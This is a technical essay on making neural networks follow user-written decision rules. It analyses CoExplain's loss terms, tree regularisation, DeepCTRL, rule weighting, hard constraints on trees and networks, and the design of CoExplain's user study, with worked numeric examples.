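The caption of the paper's overview diagram describes a different comparison, between the network's predictions and those of the user's rules. That version would work because the user tree doesn't change during training. Its predictions can serve as fixed labels, as the true incomes do, and the gradient has to pass only through the network. If the software does this, the conflict calculation above applies to CoExplain. Only the caption's version has a useful gradient, although the two versions would usually have similar values at the fidelity Chen and colleagues measured, around 97 percent.

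Since the software distills the network at every batch, it could instead calculate the printed term each time and keep the version of the network with the best total. The slider would then affect which network the user receives, but not the direction of training. The paper doesn't specify which of these methods the software uses.

### Tree regularisation

The topology term is harder to fix because it has to depend on the shape of the distilled tree, so a simple comparison of predictions can't replace it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) solved a similar problem in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. They needed a penalty on the size of the distilled tree to train networks that a small tree could imitate well.

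They measure size by the average path length, which is the number of tests that an average case passes through. In the two-question income tree, five of the ten people pass through two tests and the other five through one, so the average path length is 1.5. Like the edit distance, this number comes from a fitted tree and has no usable gradient. Wu and colleagues get round this with a second network, called a surrogate, that estimates the path length from the main network's weights:

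1. They record the main network's weights at many points during training. For each set of weights, they fit a tree to the network's predictions and calculate its average path length.
2. They train the surrogate to predict the path length from the weights. Its loss is the squared error between the predicted and the true path length, plus a small penalty on the size of its own weights.
3. They train the main network on the usual data loss plus λ times the predicted path length. The surrogate is differentiable, so backpropagation can work out how its prediction would change with each of the main network's weights.
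4. They retrain the surrogate periodically on recent examples, because old weights are a poor guide to the current network.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a path length of 6 + 2w near the current weights, where w is one of the main network's weights and currently equals 1. The predicted path length is then 8. With a λ of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, the penalty lowers w by 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, and the predicted path length falls to 7.8.

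The surrogate is hard to train because the main network may have thousands of weights, while each training step supplies only one example. Wu and colleagues added examples by drawing weights at random and by restarting the main network's training from different starting points. They report that this made the method work for networks with hundreds of neurons, which includes networks the size of CoExplain's, with about 150.

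They tested the tree penalty mainly on recurrent networks, which process sequential data, such as hourly measurements from intensive-care patients with sepsis. They compared these networks with ones trained under standard penalties on the size of the weights. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the sepsis data and a speech task, the tree penalty gave AUCs 0.05 to 0.15 higher than the standard penalties at path lengths of 20 to 30.

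A clinician who reviewed the sepsis trees found the mechanical ventilation tree sensible, because its attributes all measured breathing quality. The tree for deaths in hospital was more surprising, since it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure. This led to hypotheses about factors missing from the data.

The trees' fidelity to the networks ranged from 81.4 percent for deaths in hospital to 93.4 percent for one of the HIV outcomes. These figures are lower than CoExplain's, although the tasks had many more attributes and involved change over time. Wu and colleagues don't consider perfect fidelity desirable, because they want the network to outperform the tree on cases that a small tree handles badly. In those cases, however, someone editing the tree is working from a wrong account of the network.

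A strong penalty also made the trees more consistent. On an artificial task, seven of ten training runs with a strong penalty and different random starts produced trees with the same structure, while a weak penalty led to trees of widely varying size and shape. This kind of stability would help CoExplain's users, who have to compare successive trees. The penalty increased training time moderately. On the speech task, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with the penalty, including the surrogate's training, and 2,117 seconds without it. When the surrogate was retrained only occasionally, the average fell to 2,191 seconds.

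### What CoExplain's topology term does as written

CoExplain uses the same kind of surrogate, which Chen and colleagues call a proxy model, to predict the edit distance to the user tree. Path length wouldn't be suitable because a tree with a single test has a very short path even if it includes none of the user's rules.

The two methods differ in what the main network minimises. Wu and colleagues train the surrogate with the squared error and the main network with the surrogate's prediction. Chen and colleagues' printed loss for the main network includes the squared error between the predicted and the actual distance. That term is small when the prediction is accurate, even if the distance is large. If the distilled tree is 12 edits away from the user's and the proxy predicts 12, the term is 0. If the two trees are identical and the proxy predicts 3, the term is 9.

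Gradient descent on this term can even move the tree further from the user's. With the numbers from the last example, if the predicted edit distance is 6 + 2w and the actual distance is 10, the prediction is 8 and the slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (8 − 10) × 2 = −8. With the same λ and step size, w rises by 0.4 and the predicted distance rises from 8 to 8.8. The prediction is closer to the current actual distance, but the network has moved toward weights for which the proxy predicts a tree less similar to the user's.

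Replacing the squared error with the predicted distance would fix this, and the software may already do so. The printed equation could be shorthand that combines the proxy's and the network's training in one line. The accompanying text doesn't make this clear, because it says only that the network learns to predict both the class and the distance.

Edit distance is probably harder to predict than path length. In the task with eight cases, correcting the network's one mistake raises the average path length from 1 to 1.75, but raises the distance from the original tree from 0 to 4. The proxy would have to predict such jumps from the weights alone. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate its predictions are, or what happens without the topology term. The average distance of 6.64 edits in the user study doesn't show that the term works, because participants started from trees they had written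 and chose which of CoExplain's changes to keep.

### Changing a rule's strength after training

Penalties on the network's own output avoid these problems. The standard loss is the task loss plus λ times a rule loss. In *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, Seo, Arık and colleagues object that someone has to choose λ before training. Trying a different strength means training again. CoExplain's sliders have the same limitation, since they take effect only at the next update.

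Their method, DeepCTRL, lets the user change the strength of a rule while using the finished network. It has two encoders, each of which turns the attributes into a list of intermediate values. One is for the data and the other is for the rule. DeepCTRL multiplies the rule encoder's values by a number α between 0 and 1 and the data encoder's values by 1 − α. It then joins the two lists and passes them to a final block of layers, which makes the prediction. The loss uses the same α:

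L = α × L_rule + ρ × (1 − α) × L_task

Training draws a new α at random for each batch, usually close to 0 or 1, so that the encoders learn distinct roles. The constant ρ puts the two losses on the same scale. If the rule loss starts at 2 and the task loss at 0.5, ρ is 4 and both contribute equally at first. After training, the user can choose any α and get a prediction immediately.

DeepCTRL can also handle rules that have no smooth formula by changing an input slightly and comparing the outputs. Consider the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease. DeepCTRL raises a patient's blood pressure a little and runs the network again. If the predicted risk falls from 0.40 to 0.37, the penalty is 0.03. If the predicted risk rises, there is no penalty.

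Seo and colleagues tested DeepCTRL on a simulated double pendulum with friction. The rule, a law of physics, was that energy can't increase from one moment to the next. They chose an α for which more than 90 percent of predictions obeyed the rule on validation data, but only 80.2 percent did on test data. An ordinary network, with a fixed λ chosen to meet the same standard, reached 71.6 percent on test data.

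Other rules hold only some of the time. Seo and colleagues forecast sales using the rule that a higher price reduces sales. They trained a model on products whose price and sales had a clear negative correlation, and its forecasts for those products were best with α at 0.45. When they applied the same model to a group that included products with a weaker correlation, the best α was 0.3. For products whose sales tended to rise with price, the best α was 0.

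Data on heart disease showed a similar pattern. Patients counted as "usual" if they had both high blood pressure and heart disease, or neither. Only 30 percent of patients in the training data were usual, so the blood-pressure rule was unhelpful there. In a new population with 77 percent usual patients, the error fell steadily as α rose to 1. In another population with 40 percent, the best α was about 0.5.

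The best α therefore indicates how well a rule fits a population, but finding it normally requires true labels from that population. In the pendulum task, Seo and colleagues could choose a good α without labels by matching the share of predictions that obeyed the rule. This might not work for a rule that is more valid in some populations than in others.

In a system like CoExplain, each rule strength α would give a different network and therefore a different distilled tree. Users could adjust α with a slider and see at what strength one of their rules disappears from the tree. But CoExplain's parser builds a single network with no separate rule encoder, so the designers would have to change the architecture, perhaps by using the parsed network as the rule encoder.

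### Learning how far to trust each rule

DeepCTRL has one strength setting for its rule loss, and CoExplain has one behaviour slider for the whole user tree, but people are usually surer of some rules than of others. In *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues present a method that learns a separate weight for each rule.

The rule loss applies to statements of the form "if A, then B". It is zero where A is false, and where A is true it penalises the network for departing from B. One task in the paper was to detect faults in the systems that slow an aircraft after landing. The rule was that a flight is more likely to be faulty if the time lag between certain subsystems exceeds a threshold. For flights above the threshold, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the network's predicted probability of a fault. The penalty is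 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. It depends only on the network's output, so gradient descent can use it directly.

This rule raised the F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 46.5 to 49.0 percent. The test set contained only 20 of the faults the researchers wanted to detect, so the improvement amounts to about half a fault per run.

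The results on heart disease are more informative. Zhang and colleagues used three rules, under which risk increases with blood pressure above 129.5, age above 50, and body mass index above 25. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on different shares of the available data.

| Training data used | No rules | Blood-pressure rule | Three rules, equal weights | Three rules, learned weights |
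|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56.57% | 62.23% | 65.81% | 68.57% |
| 0.5% | 62.93% | 67.84% | 68.57% | 69.07% |
| 2.5% | 70.20% | 71.04% | 70.39% | 71.50% |
| 10% | 71.98% | 72.08% | 71.84% | 72.33% |
| 100% | 73.07% | 73.14% | 72.92% | 73.18% |

With 0.1 percent of the data, at most 14 patients, the three rules with learned weights improved accuracy by 12 points. With all the data, the gain was 0.11 points, less than the variation between runs, as the network could learn most of what the rules contained from the patient data. These rules were medically sound. A mistaken rule would presumably do the most harm when there are few cases to correct for it.

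Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1, which in the conflict calculation would let a rule override almost any majority. Their heart-disease rules constrain predictions less than the leaves of a user tree do. The rules require the predicted risk to rise with blood pressure but don't require a diagnosis for everyone above the threshold, so the data can still determine how high the risk is.

A second network weights the rules by giving each one a confidence score for each case. The scores add up to 1, and the total rule loss is the sum of each rule's loss times its score. Another term in the loss penalises scores that move too far from a prior, a set of weights chosen in advance. In the main experiment, the prior put all the weight on the blood-pressure rule because that rule had the strongest medical support.

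Without the prior, training can lower the loss by reweighting the rules instead of improving the predictions. Suppose the three rules have losses of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. With equal weights, the total is 0.14. Moving all the weight to the first rule reduces it to 0.02 without changing any prediction about a patient. When Zhang and colleagues removed the term that kept the scores near the prior, the rule with the smallest loss got the largest weight. Accuracy with the smallest training set fell from 68.57 to 64.25 percent, below the 65.81 percent for equal weights.

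Learning the weight λb during training would give CoExplain the same weakness. If gradient descent could adjust λb along with the network's weights, it would reduce λb to zero to lower the loss, since the behaviour term can only add to the total. A user who wanted the system to learn how much to trust each rule would still have to specify their initial trust in it.

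## Can a rule be guaranteed instead of encouraged?

A rule penalty discourages the network from breaking the user's rules but does not prevent it. A hard constraint is a rule that the model cannot break, whatever the data contain. Several methods impose hard constraints, but they usually reduce the model's accuracy or restrict what it can learn.

### Why no penalty is large enough

In the previous section's conflict calculation, a penalty weight λ above 1 made the network follow the rule even where every training case contradicted it. But that calculation covered only regions that contain training cases, and elsewhere a penalty has only an indirect effect.

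Suppose the user's rule predicts a low income for anyone who works 36 hours or fewer. The training data contain one person who works 30 hours and has a low income, and one who works 40 hours and has a high income. The network is a single neuron, σ(w(x − t)), so it predicts a high income above t hours, and w is its steepness. The rule covers only the first person, so the loss is

−(1 + λ) ln(1 − p(30)) − ln p(40)

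For a given w, the loss is lowest when t is approximately 35 + ln(1 + λ) / (2w). With λ at 100, this gives:

| Steepness w | Boundary t | Prediction for a new person who works 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | low |
| 2 | 36.2 | low |
| 5 | 35.5 | high, which breaks the rule |

Training keeps increasing w because steeper predictions fit both people better. This moves the boundary towards 35, and for any finite λ it eventually falls below 36. Keeping it at 36 requires a λ of about 22,000 when w is 5 and about 485 million when w is 10.

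An engineer could add an artificial example of a person who works 36 hours and use the rule to label it. That would close the gap at 36 hours, but with five attributes no finite sample covers every combination of values. The same weakness appeared in the pendulum experiment by Seo and colleagues, where predictions broke the rule more often on test data than on validation data.

### What a lock in CoExplain fixes

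A CoExplain user who is sure of a threshold can lock it. Chen and colleagues implement the lock by freezing the biases of the two first-layer neurons that represent the threshold test. A threshold update does not change any weights, so these two neurons keep computing exactly the test the user wrote.

The displayed tree may still show a different threshold, because CART refits it to the network's predictions. Suppose the user locks the hours threshold in the two-question income tree at 37. Among the people with education above 13 in the ten-person example, one works 34 hours and the next works 38. The network separates them at 37, but CART puts its threshold halfway between them, at 36. The interface could copy the locked value into the displayed tree, though Chen and colleagues don't describe this.

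The lock is weaker in a topology update, which lets every weight change. The "yes" neuron for the hours test has a weight of 1 on hours and a bias of −36, so it switches at 36 hours. If retraining lowers the weight to 0.9 while the bias stays frozen, the switching point moves to 36 / 0.9 = 40 hours. Freezing the incoming weights too would prevent this, but retraining could still reduce the weights on the two neurons' outgoing connections to zero. The neurons would then still test for exactly 36 hours, but no prediction would depend on the result, and CART may leave hours out of the new tree altogether.

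Chen and colleagues also considered freezing every rule the user wants to protect, but thought this might be too restrictive and lower accuracy. They instead chose a higher edit-distance penalty, which is another soft constraint.

### Constraints on the tree itself

If a tree makes the predictions, an algorithm can impose constraints on it directly. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees*, by Nanfack, Temple and Frénay, sorts these constraints into three types. Structure-level constraints limit the tree's size or depth. Attribute-level constraints govern how it uses the attributes. For example, a bank might require the tree to check age before earnings, as a human adviser would. Instance-level constraints concern individual cases, and might require that a tiny change to a case does not change its prediction.

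Monotonicity is an attribute-level constraint. It requires that raising a certain attribute never lowers the prediction. Suppose more education must never turn a high-income prediction into a low one. This tree breaks the rule:

```
education > 13?
├─ yes: weekly hours > 45?
│       ├─ yes: high income
│       └─ no:  low income
└─ no:  weekly hours > 40?
        ├─ yes: high income
        └─ no:  low income
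```

Someone who works 42 hours gets a high prediction at education level 12 but a low one at level 14. Detecting this problem requires comparing leaves on different branches. The tree is monotone in education only if the hours threshold on the "yes" branch is no higher than the one on the "no" branch.

Suppose the only candidate thresholds are 40 and 45, with these numbers of errors in the training data:

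| Hours threshold | Errors, education above 13 | Errors, education 13 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 45 | 1 | 3 |

Ordinary CART picks the best threshold on each branch, 45 and 40, and makes three errors with the tree above. A greedy algorithm can enforce monotonicity by rejecting any split that would break it, but the result depends on the order of growth. If it grows the lower-education branch first, it picks 40 there, then has to use 40 on the other branch too, and makes five errors. A solver that considers both branches together uses 45 on both and makes four. Guaranteeing monotonicity therefore adds at least one error here, and the greedy algorithm can add two.

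Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, present a mathematical program that searches for the best tree of a fixed depth. It treats each test, such as "hours > 36", as a yes-or-no attribute. A variable b is 1 if a given node uses a given test and 0 otherwise, and each node must use exactly one test. Other variables give each leaf a class and route the training cases through the tree. The solver maximises the number of cases that reach a leaf, which a case can do only if the leaf predicts its true class.

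A user's rules can enter this program as extra conditions. Setting b to 1 for "hours > 36" at a particular node would lock that test, and setting b to 0 for marital status at every node would ban the attribute. For a tree with a single test, monotonicity in hours is the inequality

w_no ≤ w_yes + (1 − b)

where w is 1 for a leaf that predicts a high income and 0 for one that predicts a low income, and b is 1 if the node tests hours. When b is 1, the "no" leaf can predict a high income only if the "yes" leaf does too. When b is 0, the inequality has no effect. A larger tree needs a similar condition for every pair of leaves that a rise in hours could connect.

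The drawback is computing time. Finding the most accurate tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for such programs have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. Another family of exact methods saves and reuses solutions to parts of the tree, and its running time depends mainly on the number of attributes and their possible values. CoExplain's trees, with a depth of four and at most five attributes, should be among the easier cases, though continuous attributes with many possible thresholds slow the search.

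Constrained tree learning doesn't always produce a guarantee. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability* (Nanfack, 2022) presents one method that only encourages fairness and another that uses a solver to enforce expert knowledge strictly. A constraint also applies only to the model trained under it. Nanfack and colleagues warn that a fair network can yield an unfair distilled tree if the tree-growing algorithm doesn't include the fairness constraint. Likewise, if the network makes the actual predictions, distilling it into a monotone tree doesn't guarantee that those predictions are monotone.

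### Networks that may only choose a rule

Okajima and Sadamasa (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks Constrained by Decision Rules*, build the constraint into the network. The network must select a rule from a given list rather than predict a class directly, and the selected rule determines the prediction.

Each rule has a condition and a probability for each class, calculated by counting training cases. If seven of the eight people who meet the condition have high incomes, the probability of a high income is (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8. The added 1 and 2 smooth estimates based on small counts. The network gives every rule a score, discards the rules whose conditions are false for the current case, and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

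Suppose the scores for one person are 2 for "education > 13", 1 for "hours > 36" and 5 for "married". The person is unmarried, so the third rule is excluded despite its high score, and the other two get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If these two rules predict a high income with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, training uses the weighted average, 0.75. After training, the network uses only the most probable rule, so it predicts a high income with probability 0.8 and shows "education > 13" as the reason.

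Okajima and Sadamasa tested the method on time series and written reviews. Most of the rules came from the paths of a random forest. The table gives error rates for four of the eight datasets. "Base network" is the same kind of network without the rule constraint. The last two columns give the constrained network's error rates when there is a limit on how many different rules it may use across all cases.

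| Dataset | Base network | Constrained, no limit | Constrained, 100 rules | Constrained, 10 rules | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry spectra | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| FordA time series | 9.4% | 9.6% | 11.4% | 19.3% | 33.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 13.6% | 13.4% | 11.9% | 16.2% | 26.3% |
| Yelp business reviews | 5.4% | 5.4% | 9.1% | 18.7% | 15.3% |

Without a limit, the constraint barely reduced accuracy, but the network used between 117 and 690 different rules on these datasets. The comparison with CART somewhat favors the network, which selected its rules using the raw signal or text, whereas CART had only summary attributes, such as averages over time or whether a word appeared. With a table of five named attributes, the network has no extra information.

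The guarantee also ensures only that some rule supports each decision, not that the network follows a particular rule. Person G in the earlier example has an education level of 10 and works 50 hours. If the list contains both "education ≤ 13: low income" and "hours > 36: high income", the network may predict either. A user could prevent this by making the rules mutually exclusive, like the paths of a tree. But then only one rule would apply to each person, so that rule would determine the prediction and the network would behave exactly like the tree.

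Favouring human-made rules raised the error rate. Okajima and Sadamasa added 2,223 rules based on a dictionary of positive and negative words, such as "amazing" and "worst". When these rules had the same prior weight as the automatic ones, they made up 14 percent of the rules in use on the film reviews, and the error rate was 13.4 percent. With 100 times the weight, their share rose to 91 percent and the error rate to 23 percent. In that version, the network most often selected a default rule that is true of every review and gives each class a probability of 0.5. It used this rule for 7,895 of the 25,000 test reviews. Each of these decisions had a supporting rule, as the method guarantees, but the rule gave no reason to choose one class over the other.

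### Exact rules with edits that can be withdrawn

In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, O'Hare (2026) writes a rule into a network exactly and then prevents gradient descent from changing it. The preprint considers organisations that all apply the same published rule, such as a safety limit for spacecraft parts. Each has private test records showing where the rule is wrong for its own parts, and none wants to share them.

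The network avoids sigmoids. When the attributes are whole numbers, the two-question income tree can be written as

f = 1 − ReLU(14 − education) − ReLU(37 − hours)

with a prediction of high income when f is at least 0.5. If a person meets both conditions, f is 1. If either fails, it fails by at least 1, so f is 0 or less. The network therefore agrees with the rule for every valid input. O'Hare compiled a real limit for power transistors in a similar way and found no disagreements over 33 million inputs.

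An organisation can change the network only by submitting a declaration with a few fixed fields, such as "in town B, require at least 40 hours". A program turns the declaration into a spare neuron, and the network subtracts that neuron's output from f:

ReLU(40 − hours − 40 × (1 − B))

B is 1 for people in town B and 0 for everyone else. Someone in town B with enough education who works 38 hours now gets f = 1 − 2 = −1, which means a low income. In any other town, the last term keeps the neuron at 0, so the edit can't affect anyone there. Resetting the neuron's weights withdraws the edit and restores the previous network exactly. The same method works on top of a trained network if the neuron's output weight is large enough to override the network's highest output in the affected region.

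O'Hare tested this combination on synthetic data. A network learned a shared pattern from 300 records, and each of three organisations then used 30 private records to choose an edit. The combination was 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the network alone and 3.1 points more accurate than the same kind of edits applied to the published rule. Both comparisons favoured the combination by design, because the network alone lacked the private exceptions and the published rule lacked the shared pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning matched the combination when its settings were chosen using the test answers, which real users don't have. With only ten private records, fine-tuning a better-trained network was slightly more accurate than the combination.

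These edits have a guaranteed scope, but they may still be wrong. An organisation's software proposes an edit only if the edit improves the fit to the records by more than chance would explain. When O'Hare gave organisations one another's records by mistake, an edit still passed this check 78 percent of the time, and 83 percent of those edits were worse than the published rule. The edits can also only make the rule stricter, so they can't correct one that is already too strict.

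O'Hare concedes that a table of exceptions, run beside the rule or the trained network, would make the same decisions. Such a table would be easier to read, and withdrawing an edit would mean deleting a row. The advantage of weights is that one file contains everything and one procedure can check it.

This concession suggests a simple way for CoExplain to guarantee locked rules. The system could check the user's locked rules first, return their answer wherever they apply, and use the network only for the remaining cases. Retraining on more data could then no longer weaken a locked rule, but it also couldn't correct a mistaken one, so the interface should show how often each locked rule contradicts the true labels.

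### The case for deploying the tree

Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that if a readable model is accurate enough, people should deploy it instead of the network. She reasons that an explanation is wrong about some cases unless it matches the network perfectly, and a perfect match would make the network unnecessary. Vidal and Ferry quote a line by Rudin and others, "understandable models have understandable flaws," meaning that a person can find a readable model's mistakes by reading it.

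The argument depends on having a readable model of similar accuracy. One reason to expect this is the Rashomon effect, the common finding that many quite different models predict almost equally well. If a small tree is among them, choosing it loses little accuracy.

Deploying the tree would remove several problems in CoExplain's loop. The tree on the screen would be the model, so fidelity would no longer be a concern. The model would apply a threshold of 37 exactly in every case, and one could check monotonicity by comparing a few leaves.

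A neural network is sometimes the better learner, which is a good reason to use one during training. Craven and Shavlik's distilled trees were more accurate than trees grown directly on the data, and gradient descent can refine a user's tree towards several goals at once. In the CoExplain session described earlier, the first update raised the accuracy of one participant's tree from 66 to 72 percent. In both examples, the improved model was a tree that could have been deployed without the network, so neither shows that the network should make the final predictions.

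The reply is stronger when no small tree is nearly as accurate as the network. On the FordA time series, a CART tree made more than three times as many errors as the network. Vidal and Ferry, who favour readable models, say that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks and that random forests and similar combinations of trees do better.

### Which accuracy comparison would settle it?

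Recent comparisons don't show that either trees or networks perform better in general. In Dmitruka and Freivalds' power-grid study, the distilled tree outperformed its network, while Farooq and Iqbal's tree-based drone model did worse than the networks. Vidal and Ferry review studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than greedy ones, so a comparison that uses only CART, a greedy method, may overstate the network's advantage.

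O'Hare's synthetic tests suggest one reason for such mixed results. When the true exceptions fit the form the declarations allowed, edits learned from 30 records per organisation were 2.5 points more accurate than a large network trained on all organisations' records, and 3.7 points more accurate than boosted trees, another way of combining many trees. When all organisations shared the same exception, the boosted trees won by 2.4 points because they could learn it from three times as many records. A simple model with the right structure can beat a flexible one when data are scarce, but users rarely know in advance whether the structure is right.

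The choice therefore needs a direct test on the task. The test should compare at least the network, its distilled tree and an optimal tree that obeys the user's constraints, all using the same attributes. The test cases should come from the population where the model will be used. Before seeing the results, the people responsible should decide how much accuracy they would give up for a readable model. O'Hare used a margin of two points for a similar purpose.

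A distilled tree can be less accurate than the network only because of cases where the two disagree, so fidelity limits the possible loss, to 2.5 points in CoExplain's income task. Those cases are also enough to estimate the loss more precisely. Suppose the tree and the network disagree on 30 of 1,000 test cases, and the network is right on 20 and the tree on 10. The network is one point more accurate, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, so the test can't rule out a loss of more than two points. With 4,000 cases and the same proportions, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the tree passes.

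An average loss of one point could be unacceptable if it falls mostly on one group of people, so the same comparison is needed for each group that matters. If the tree passes, there is little reason to keep the network. If it fails, the network can stay, and any rule that must never be broken can go in a table that runs before the network.

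## Does editing the tree make the model do what the user meant?

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people. Participants who edited a tree predicted their model's output much better than participants who only read one, and their models came closer to a set of guideline rules. But the researchers supplied those rules and didn't separately measure what each participant wanted the model to do.

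### What people did without AI help

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues ran an elicitation study with 14 people to learn what users need. In hour-long video calls, participants used a basic tree editor that displayed the accuracy of their rules. For each task, the researchers gave them a guideline rule as background and asked them to write a rule they understood and agreed with, try to make it accurate, and think aloud as they worked.

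Most participants preferred their own rules to the more accurate guideline rules. One kept the house-price guideline, but only because she already believed that larger and better-built houses cost more. Another said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

Participants then saw real cases with the true answers and could revise their rules. Most revised them several times but struggled to reach an accuracy they were happy with. One threw out her rules after four rounds and started again. One person who wanted help with thresholds suggested the tool could give the normal resting blood pressure.

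### How the main study worked

The main study had 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, from 18 majors at one university. Chen and colleagues divided them into three groups. The read-only group saw a tree distilled from a trained network. The manual group wrote and edited a tree without AI help. The CoExplain group could also ask the AI to improve the tree.

Each participant did all three tasks in random order, with 20 cases per task. For each case, they went through these steps:

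1. Edit the tree, if they were in one of the two editing groups.
2. Guess the AI's prediction without looking at the tree.
3. Look at the tree and guess again.
4. See the AI's prediction and the true answer.

The researchers split each dataset by gender or house age so that the AI and the guideline rules would disagree. To make each guideline rule, they trained a second network on the part that the AI didn't learn from and distilled that network into a tree. They compare this rule to textbook knowledge that doesn't quite fit real cases. The type of mismatch varied between datasets. The two sets of houses differed most in their attributes but had similar shares of high and low prices, while the two sets of heart patients had similar attributes but quite different rates of disease.

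The editing groups were instructed to begin by defining a rule, with the guideline rule as a starting point, and the software built the model from what they wrote. They did not begin with the trained network's tree, so the study didn't test the first half of the loop, in which a user reads a tree distilled from an existing network and corrects it.

### The main results

The figures below are averages over the three tasks. "Original data" means the part of each dataset that the AI was trained on, and "guideline data" means the part that the guideline rules are based on. The researchers measured accuracy on test cases from each part.

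| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance to the guideline rules | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edits by the participant | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | none | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time | none | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

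Manual editing lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 points compared with the read-only network. The CoExplain group's models recovered about half of that loss, and the group also spent 53 percent less time editing.

On the guideline data, both editing groups had much higher averages than the read-only group, but the main effect of the condition was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the statistical model also included the number of editing rounds, which had a significant effect. The read-only group had no editing rounds, so the two variables overlap, and the estimated effect of the rounds may include part of the difference between the groups. The effect of the condition also varied strongly between tasks, so the averages may not describe any single task well.

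The two measures of closeness to the guidelines also gave conflicting results. The CoExplain group's trees were structurally about twice as far from the guideline rules as the manual group's trees, but the CoExplain group's models were slightly more accurate on the guideline data.

### Is a person's own tree easier to predict?

The user prediction score is the share of cases in which a participant correctly guessed the AI's output. The table shows the scores before and after participants looked at the tree.

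| Task | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

Both editing groups did significantly better than the read-only group but didn't differ significantly from each other. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the generation effect, a finding from psychology that people remember material better if they produce it themselves.

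That may well be part of the explanation, but the editing groups also had an easier test, because they were guessing the output of a model built from their own rules. As one participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." In the extreme case, someone who writes a tree that predicts a low income for everybody can guess its output every time. A high score shows that people know what their model does, which is useful, but not that the model is right.

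The editing groups could edit their model to match the rule they had studied, but the read-only group studied one rule and had to predict the behavior of a model trained on different data. To separate the effects of editing and familiar rules, the researchers could have given another group trees that other participants had edited. If those readers scored nearly as well as the editors, the editors' advantage would come mostly from the trees' content.

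The read-only scores are also surprisingly low, given that participants could see the tree. The distilled trees matched their networks on about 97 percent of cases on average, so anyone who followed the right path each time should have scored close to that. The read-only group scored 61.9 percent on house prices, so most of their errors came from how they used the tree. Some may have misread it, and others may have ignored it when they disagreed. One participant objected that the tree predicted a low price for a house with more bedrooms, "when logically it should be high."

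Chen and colleagues write that seeing the tree helped the editing groups more than the read-only group. In percentage points, this is true only for house prices. On heart disease, the read-only group gained 13.9 points, the manual group 3.6 and the CoExplain group 9.5. The editing groups had less room to improve, so we also calculated the share of wrong guesses that disappeared once participants saw the tree. Averaged over the tasks, this was about 22 percent for the read-only group, 37 percent for the manual group and 50 percent for the CoExplain group.

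Participants also rated how well they understood the AI's decisions, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.31 for the read-only group, 1.69 for the manual group and 1.36 for the CoExplain group. People can understand a model better and still trust it less, so these ratings are compatible with an earlier finding about trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports that asking people for feedback on a model lowered both their trust in it and their impression of its accuracy.

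### Whose rules were the target?

The study measures alignment by how well the final model predicts the guideline data and how close its tree is to the guideline rules. Participants score higher on both measures if they keep to the rules they were given. But in the elicitation study, most people preferred to replace those rules with their own.

Suppose the guideline rule is the two-question income tree, which tests education and then hours. One participant thinks that investment gains are a better sign of a high income and writes this tree:

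```
any investment gain?
├─ yes: high income
└─ no:  low income
```

Turning the guideline tree into the participant's tree takes three edits: changing the education test into a test for investment gain, deleting the hours test, and deleting the leftover leaf. Even if the final model follows that tree perfectly, its distance from the guideline is 3. Another participant copies the guideline tree without believing it and gets a distance of 0. On this measure, the second model is better aligned, although only the first does what its user meant.

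The participants' comments suggest that many felt the model followed their intentions. One person in the manual group said that adjusting the rules changed the AI's predictions to match. The design nearly guarantees this for that group, because the software built the model directly from the participant's tree. The CoExplain group is a harder test because retraining could change their rules, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often the final networks agreed with the trees those participants had written.

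A study can measure people's intentions by asking them to judge cases before they build anything. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) did this with 37 people who had no programming experience. Each participant imagined running a YouTube channel and labeled 100 comments "keep" or "remove". They then built filters, and the researchers scored each filter against that person's own labels, so a filter scored well only if it matched its user's preferences, even unusual ones.

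People's labels aren't a perfect record of what they want either, because people can label inconsistently or change their minds. Wang and colleagues asked participants to correct their earlier labels if their criteria changed. Researchers could test CoExplain in a similar way by asking participants to estimate some house prices before seeing the guideline rule, then checking whether editing brought the model closer to those estimates.

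### Were the groups comparable?

Chen and colleagues write that they randomly assigned participants to the three groups, but the manual group appears to be the same 14 people who took part in the elicitation study. Both groups have 14 members, labeled E1 to E14 in the paper. In describing the elicitation study, Chen and colleagues also write that its participants guessed the AI's predictions after editing, and that the main evaluation includes those results.

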